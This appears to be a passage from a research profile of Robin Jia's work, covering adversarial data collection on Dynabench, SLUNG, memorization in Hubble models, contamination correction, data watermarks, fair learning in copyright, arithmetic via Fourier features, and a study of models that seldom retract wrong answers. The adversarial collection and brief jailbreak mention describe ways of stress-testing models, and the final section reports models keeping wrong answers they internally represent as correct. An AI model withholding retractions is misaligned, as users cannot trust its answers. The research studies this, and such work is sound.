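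On Dynabench, the platform Jia worked on at Facebook, people write new examples, whereas active learning can only choose among existing ones. As Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dynabench*, a person types an example, sees the model's answer immediately and tries to find an input that the model gets wrong but another person would get right. Other people check the examples that the model got wrong. Researchers then use the data to test current models and train a stronger one, which becomes the target for the next round.

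The platform started with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. After human checks, the share of examples that fooled the models ranged from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these rates across tasks because the models and interfaces differed. The hate speech project, which hired and trained its own analysts, offers some evidence that the cycle works. Its models made fewer errors over four rounds, and the final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

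In a follow-up, *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), researchers uploaded their models so that the platform could run them itself and compare their memory use, speed and robustness as well as their accuracy.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that standard benchmarks were failing but thought that building test sets from a model's errors was the wrong remedy. Such a test set leaves out whatever that model already does well, even if the task depends on it. It may also be less varied, because its examples cluster around a few weaknesses. A new model can score better by making different mistakes rather than fewer, because the test does not include the new mistakes. Bowman and Dahl preferred better-designed conventional test sets, with more reliable labels, more examples and separate checks for social bias.

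Kiela and colleagues had anticipated some of these problems. They suggested using several models as targets, keeping the tests from earlier rounds and mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones. They also acknowledged that adversarial examples are expensive to collect. An example in an earlier adversarial inference dataset cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 in two conventional datasets.

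The concern about variety is one that an experiment can test. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of data collection, where earlier studies had run between one and three. Jia was one of the paper's three senior authors. To make so many rounds affordable, they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books. Crowdworkers wrote sentences that a paragraph either did or did not imply, under one of three conditions:

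- no model to fool
- a model that stayed the same throughout
- a model that the researchers retrained after every round

Each condition produced 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed checks by other workers. The researchers and five outside experts wrote a separate test set of about 1,000 examples without trying to fool any model, so its design did not favour adversarial training data.

Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on data from the third condition made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It scored 84.4%, which implies about 79% for the ordinary-data model, while people scored 93.2%. The adversarial sentences were also more varied, contrary to what Bowman and Dahl feared. They were longer, used more distinct words, and had labels that were harder to guess without reading the paragraph. Each adversarial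 sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better value.

The benefit was limited to new sentences about the same ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, none of the three kinds of data made the model noticeably better than it had been before the experiment. Wallace and colleagues could only suggest that a larger project would produce a more general benefit. Their experiment also answers only part of the criticism, because it shows that adversarial examples can be good for training, while Bowman and Dahl were mainly concerned with testing. Wallace and colleagues themselves used a non-adversarial test set to show the benefit.

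### Learning from risky text without producing it

Adversarial collection adds difficult material to the training data, but developers of language models often filter out toxic or copyrighted text so that the model will not produce anything like it. A model trained on little abusive text is worse at recognising abuse. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proposed SLUNG, a way to keep such text in the training data.

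A language model normally learns by predicting every token in a document from the tokens before it. SLUNG first labels each token as high-risk or low-risk. Low-risk tokens keep the usual loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For high-risk tokens, the masked version sets the loss to zero, so the model is not trained to predict them. The unlikelihood version uses −log(1 − *p*), which penalises the model for giving them a high probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 2.3 if the model gave the token a probability of 90%, but only 0.1 if it gave 10%.

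In both versions, the model can still use the risky tokens as context when it predicts what follows. For example, to predict a calm reply to an insult, the model has to interpret the insult to some degree.

Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They repeated the last stretch of its training, about 4 billion tokens, but replaced roughly 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. They then measured the toxicity of the model's continuations of 2,000 prompts. To measure understanding, they trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the model's internal activity.

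Both versions of SLUNG made toxic comments easier to detect than ordinary training on the same documents did, and the models wrote less toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from those documents did not improve detection, so the toxic sentences were useful. The unlikelihood version made the model slightly worse than the masked version did at predicting harmless Reddit text. In a shorter experiment with increasing amounts of toxic data, the masked version's output became somewhat more toxic, though much less so than with ordinary training.

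The second experiment used facts about invented authors as a stand-in for copyrighted material, which a model should perhaps know about but not reproduce. The researchers trained OLMo on these facts and marked the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked OLMo questions about the authors and had GPT-4o grade the answers. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
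|---|---|---|---|
| None on these authors | 57.5 | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary | 34.3 | 28.2 | 51.4 |
| SLUNG, masked | 4.1 | 20.8 | 44.0 |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | 1.5 | 22.3 | 43.6 |

The untrained model often used names because it copied them from the questions. The SLUNG models switched to "he" or "she" and still gave many of the facts, though fewer than the model with ordinary training. Names are short and easy to mark, but deciding which tokens are risky would be much harder in a copyrighted novel, where almost any passage could be a problem.

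The toxicity test also does not show whether a model that recognises abuse will respond to it well, since a classifier can find a signal inside a model that the model does not use in its replies. Wang and colleagues have not yet trained a model with SLUNG from the beginning. They say this would be necessary to test whether it resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, because the earlier training data could otherwise have contained some risky text.

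## Studying what language models memorize and how they compute

Unknown earlier training data limited the SLUNG experiments, and it also makes memorization hard to study. A model that can recite a sentence may have seen it many times, or the sentence may just be easy to predict. To tell which, researchers need to control the training data.

### Hubble

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *HUBBLE* with pairs of language models. Each pair has a standard model, trained on a large body of English web text, and a perturbed model, trained the same way on the same text with extra passages inserted. Researchers can therefore trace differences between the two models to the inserted passages. The eight core models have either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and were trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of text.

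The planted passages represent three risks. For copyright, the team used extracts from books and Wikipedia, along with sentences that have a close paraphrase. For privacy, it used invented biographies, European court cases and chat logs. For test-set contamination, in which training data includes a benchmark's questions and answers, it used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects, and from several other benchmarks.

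Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many copies of each passage to plant, from 0 to 256, and used the passages with zero copies as a control group. To keep the counts accurate, they first removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the passages. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and it did not reduce the models' general ability.

Memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the corpus. Sixteen copies amount to one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus but one per 31 billion in the larger, and the models trained on the larger corpus memorized less on nearly every task. The 8-billion-parameter models needed fewer copies to memorize a passage than the 1-billion-parameter models did. In the smaller corpus, even one copy of a test question raised accuracy on three benchmarks.

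To study how timing affects memorization, the team trained six more models and inserted the passages during only part of each run. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread throughout training.

Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger corpus and placing it early in training. Early placement is only useful if developers can identify the sensitive text, in which case they could often leave it out. The timing experiments used only 1-billion-parameter models. Even the study's larger corpus is small by commercial standards, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many.

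The amount of memorization researchers find also depends on how they test for it, and one test may miss what another detects. One 8-billion-parameter model had a clearly lower loss on Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data than on unseen passages, but it was better at continuing passages word for word only when they appeared at least 16 times. When a biography appeared 16 times, an attacker who knew most of its details could infer a missing one almost every time, while an attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

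Removing memorized text afterwards is also difficult. The team tried three "unlearning" methods on half of the passages that had 256 copies. All three damaged the model's memory of the other half as well, which it was supposed to keep.

### Correcting contaminated test scores

Perturbed Hubble models, which had seen benchmark questions in training, mostly did no better on new questions from those benchmarks, so a contaminated score overstates what a model can do. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to correct such scores. A developer plants some test questions in the training data at known, random rates. The developer then uses them to learn how a signal of memorization, such as an unusually low loss, relates to the probability that the model trained on a question.

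For each question *i*, let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Let *c*ᵢ be the estimated probability that the question was in the training data, and *q*ᵢ the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it. The combined correction for *n* questions is

score = (1/*n*) Σ [*c*ᵢ*q*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ]

If a model gets a question right when *c* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.4, the answer earns 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 points instead of 1. The researchers estimated *q* from another language model's answers. A simpler correction, weighting, doesn't need *q*. It weights each question in proportion to 1 − *c*, so questions the model has probably seen count for less.

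Hubble makes it possible to check these corrections against the standard model's score, which they should recover. The researchers simulated 500-question MMLU tests in which 30% of the questions were contaminated. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

| Contaminated questions | No correction | Weighting | Combined correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
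| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The combined correction works very well when contamination is heavy and random. When the contaminated questions are easy, it makes the score much worse, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. This is a serious problem in practice because a developer may not know whether the accidentally leaked questions were easy or hard.

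Ten planted examples were enough to calibrate the weighting method. When contamination was heavy, planted Wikipedia passages worked about as well as questions from the benchmark. But Hubble's core models were trained on exact copies of questions, so the simulation does not cover reworded questions, which also leak into training data.

### Data watermarks

Only a developer can add test data directly to a training run, but rightholders can use data watermarks to detect whether a model was trained on their documents. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes a four-step test for this.

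1. The rightholder draws a random mark, such as a string of characters, and inserts it in many documents before publication.
2. Once a model is available, the rightholder measures its average loss on the mark.
3. The rightholder measures its loss on many other marks, drawn in the same way but never used.
4. The p-value is the share of unused marks on which the loss is lower than on the real one.

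Suppose the rightholder tests 999 unused marks and the model has a higher loss on all of them than on the real mark. The share of unused marks with a lower loss is zero, but 999 comparisons can't justify a p-value of exactly zero. The standard remedy is to count the real mark too, which gives (0 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.001. If 24 unused marks had a lower loss, the p-value would be 25/1,000, or 0.025.

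The test is valid because the real mark is drawn at random. If a model was not trained on the documents, the real mark is one of 1,000 random strings and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the lowest loss, whatever the model's design. A rightholder who accepts only p-values of 0.001 or less will, on average, wrongly accuse the developers of at most one in 1,000 models that were not trained on the documents.

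The researchers also tried replacing letters with Unicode lookalikes, characters from other alphabets that look the same to a reader. These are harder to see, but they became weaker when several rightholders used them. Random strings did not have this problem, and longer strings gave a clearer result.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. They looked for hashes, which are strings that software computes from files or text. Hashes look random, so they can stand in for watermarks. The researchers could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least about 90 times. Some 128-character hashes gave very strong results with far fewer occurrences, in one case only 12. However, two hashes with many occurrences gave weak results because most of the copies were in a single document. A newspaper or a prolific blogger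 could realistically mark 90 documents, but a novelist with only one book could not.

A rights holder must also have marked the documents before releasing them, so the test does not work for documents that are already public. It requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to text, which many companies do not provide. The test fails if the developer has removed the marks, and random strings are easy to remove.

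*Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last two problems by using an invented fact as the mark. In the main example, a language model writes many different texts about "Heritage Pie", a fictional dish from Argentina that contains pheasant, okra and papaya. The test compares the tested model's loss on the true version of the fact with its loss on 1,000 versions with other countries or ingredients.

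The Heritage Pie texts are each worded differently, so filters that remove duplicates did not catch them. Another filter was designed to find watermarks by flagging word sequences with an unusual frequency or loss. It easily picked out random strings and repeated passages, but it could not separate the Heritage Pie texts from ordinary ones without discarding a lot of training data.

When a company doesn't reveal probabilities, the rightholder can ask the model about the dish, Heritage Pie. Cui and colleagues trained OLMo-7B further on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 watermark documents, then trained it to answer trivia questions. The model gave the right details about Heritage Pie 76.5% of the time, far above chance.

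This was a favourable test because the watermarks made up roughly half a percent of the added text, much more than one rightholder's documents would in a full training run. They also appeared near the end of training, when Hubble's models memorized most. Cui and colleagues also trained models from scratch, but only small ones, and the watermark weakened as the amount of other text grew.

### Memorization and copyright law

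Detecting a document in the training data does not show whether using it was legal. In the United States, AI companies argue that training is fair use, an exception to copyright that courts decide by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

Much technical research on copyright compares a model's output with protected works. In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that courts should also examine how developers trained the model. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a sufficiently contrived prompt can make it produce almost anything. A matching output alone therefore does not prove infringement. The researchers define fair learning as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data".

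They applied this definition to Pythia, an open language model whose developers trained it on 22 datasets and repeated some of them up to three times. A random split had kept some documents out of training, so the researchers could compare them with similar documents that were included. Repeating datasets had almost no effect on memorization. The *New York Times* alleges in its lawsuit against Microsoft that its articles received extra weight in training, but this does not necessarily mean that they were memorized more, although Hubble shows that dozens of copies can have a large effect.

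The researchers also estimated the effect of leaving out a whole dataset. They predicted the largest changes for court documents and biomedical papers, but they based this on a correlation across 22 datasets and did not retrain the model. They suggest using such estimates to choose which experiments to run.

Under this procedure, a copyright holder who sues would first show ownership and evidence of copying. The court could then require the developer, who has the data and the expertise, to show that its training choices did not substantially increase memorization. After the developer disclosed its analysis, the copyright holder would have to point to a specific unfair choice or a gap in the evidence. The judge would then decide how much memorization is too much.

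Wei and colleagues do not propose a number for that threshold, so similar cases could end differently. Technical guidelines could make decisions more consistent, but the researchers warn that large companies might shape the guidelines in their own interest.

Their measurements also don't distinguish facts, which copyright does not protect, from an author's expression of them. They cite an objection by the legal scholar Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues that technical definitions of privacy, the source of some of these measures, can differ from copyright. A model could also memorize very little and still damage the market for the works it learned from. Fair learning is therefore more useful as evidence in a fair use case than as a replacement for one.

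Some of Jia's co-authored papers comment on policy. The fair learning paper takes no position on what copyright law should be. The watermark paper supports tools for authors who want to opt out of training, but acknowledges that people can abuse copyright for censorship. The spiking paper argues that outside auditors need more than query access to a model, and that developers could help by releasing their planted data. ALLeGRo Lab's page has no statement from Jia on AI risk, safety or regulation.

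### How models add numbers

In Hubble, researchers change the training data to see what a model retains, while researchers in mechanistic interpretability change the model's internal activity. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the second approach in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer language model, after training it further to add two numbers up to 260. It answered 99.7% of test questions correctly.

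Before it answers, the model gives every number from 0 to 520 a score. Zhou and colleagues used Fourier analysis to break these scores down into waves that rise and fall at regular intervals along the number line. In simplified form, the score for a number *n* when the correct answer is *s* is

score(*n*) ≈ Σ *a*ₜ cos(2π(*n* − *s*)/*t*)

where *t* is the period of a wave and *a*ₜ its strength. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 favours even numbers, and one with period 10 favours numbers that end in 8. Waves with long periods favour numbers near 108. A rough estimate of the size is then enough, because 108 is the only number ending in 8 that is close to it.

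To test whether the model uses these waves, the researchers filtered them out of its two main types of component, attention layers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, and MLPs process each position separately. The table shows accuracy in percent after each filter.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
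| Long periods | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short periods | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The MLPs do most of the estimating, and attention does most of the calculation of the last digit. The errors fit this explanation. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model was often wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in attention, its errors were smaller than 6.

Another intervention traced the waves to the model's number vectors, which acquire periodic patterns as the model learns to predict text. A smaller GPT-2 that learned addition from scratch reached only 54% accuracy. When the researchers gave it the number vectors from a GPT-2 already trained on text and kept them fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

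The evidence for other models is weaker. GPT-4's errors on these sums were always multiples of 10, which fits the same mechanism, but the researchers could not examine its internal computations. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a later paper that Jia co-wrote, shows that periodic patterns alone are poor evidence of the mechanism, because they appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. Vectors can also contain a strong wave with period 10 even when a simple classifier cannot sort them by last digit. The filtering experiments are therefore more convincing than the patterns.

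Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, turned the discovery into a new way to represent numbers, which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Most language models split long numbers into several tokens. Fourier Number Embedding (FoNE) uses a single token and places the number *x* on a series of circles, one for each digit:

φ(*x*, *T*) = (cos(2π*x*/*T*), sin(2π*x*/*T*)), with *T* = …, 0.1, 1, 10, 100, …

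The position on each circle gives the remainder after dividing the number by the circle's period, *T*. For 4.17, circles with periods 0.1, 1 and 10 give 0.07, 0.17 and 4.17. The circle with period 10 would be enough in theory, but 4.17 and 4.18 are so close together on it that a network could hardly distinguish them. On the circle with period 0.1, they are a tenth of a turn apart.

A small model with FoNE reached 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition after 6,400 training examples, while models with standard number tokens needed 409,600. FoNE was also the only method tested that made no errors on more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication.

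These models learned only arithmetic, which a calculator already does perfectly. FoNE will matter more if it helps general language models work with numbers in text and tables, but so far the main evidence for this is about efficiency. In one set of tables, FoNE used an average of 149 tokens for the numbers, compared with 330 when every digit was a token. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) proposes its own criteria for such encodings and concludes that FoNE does not meet them, although it agrees that the circles make addition simple.

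### When models retract wrong answers

Jia has also used interventions to study errors. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), from his work with Yuqing Yang, examines whether models take back wrong answers they have just given. Models are able to do this but rarely do.

The researchers used probes, simple classifiers like the one in the SLUNG toxicity test, to detect whether the model represented its answer as correct, which they call the model's belief. A representation that a probe detects may not affect what the model writes, so they also used steering, which changes the model's internal activity directly. Steering the belief changed whether the model retracted its answer, which shows that the belief is a cause of this behaviour.

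The model's belief about its answer affected both its next words and its attention. The same mechanism was present after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example responses. A model tends not to retract a wrong answer that it represents as correct, so the lack of a retraction is not a reliable sign that the answer is right.
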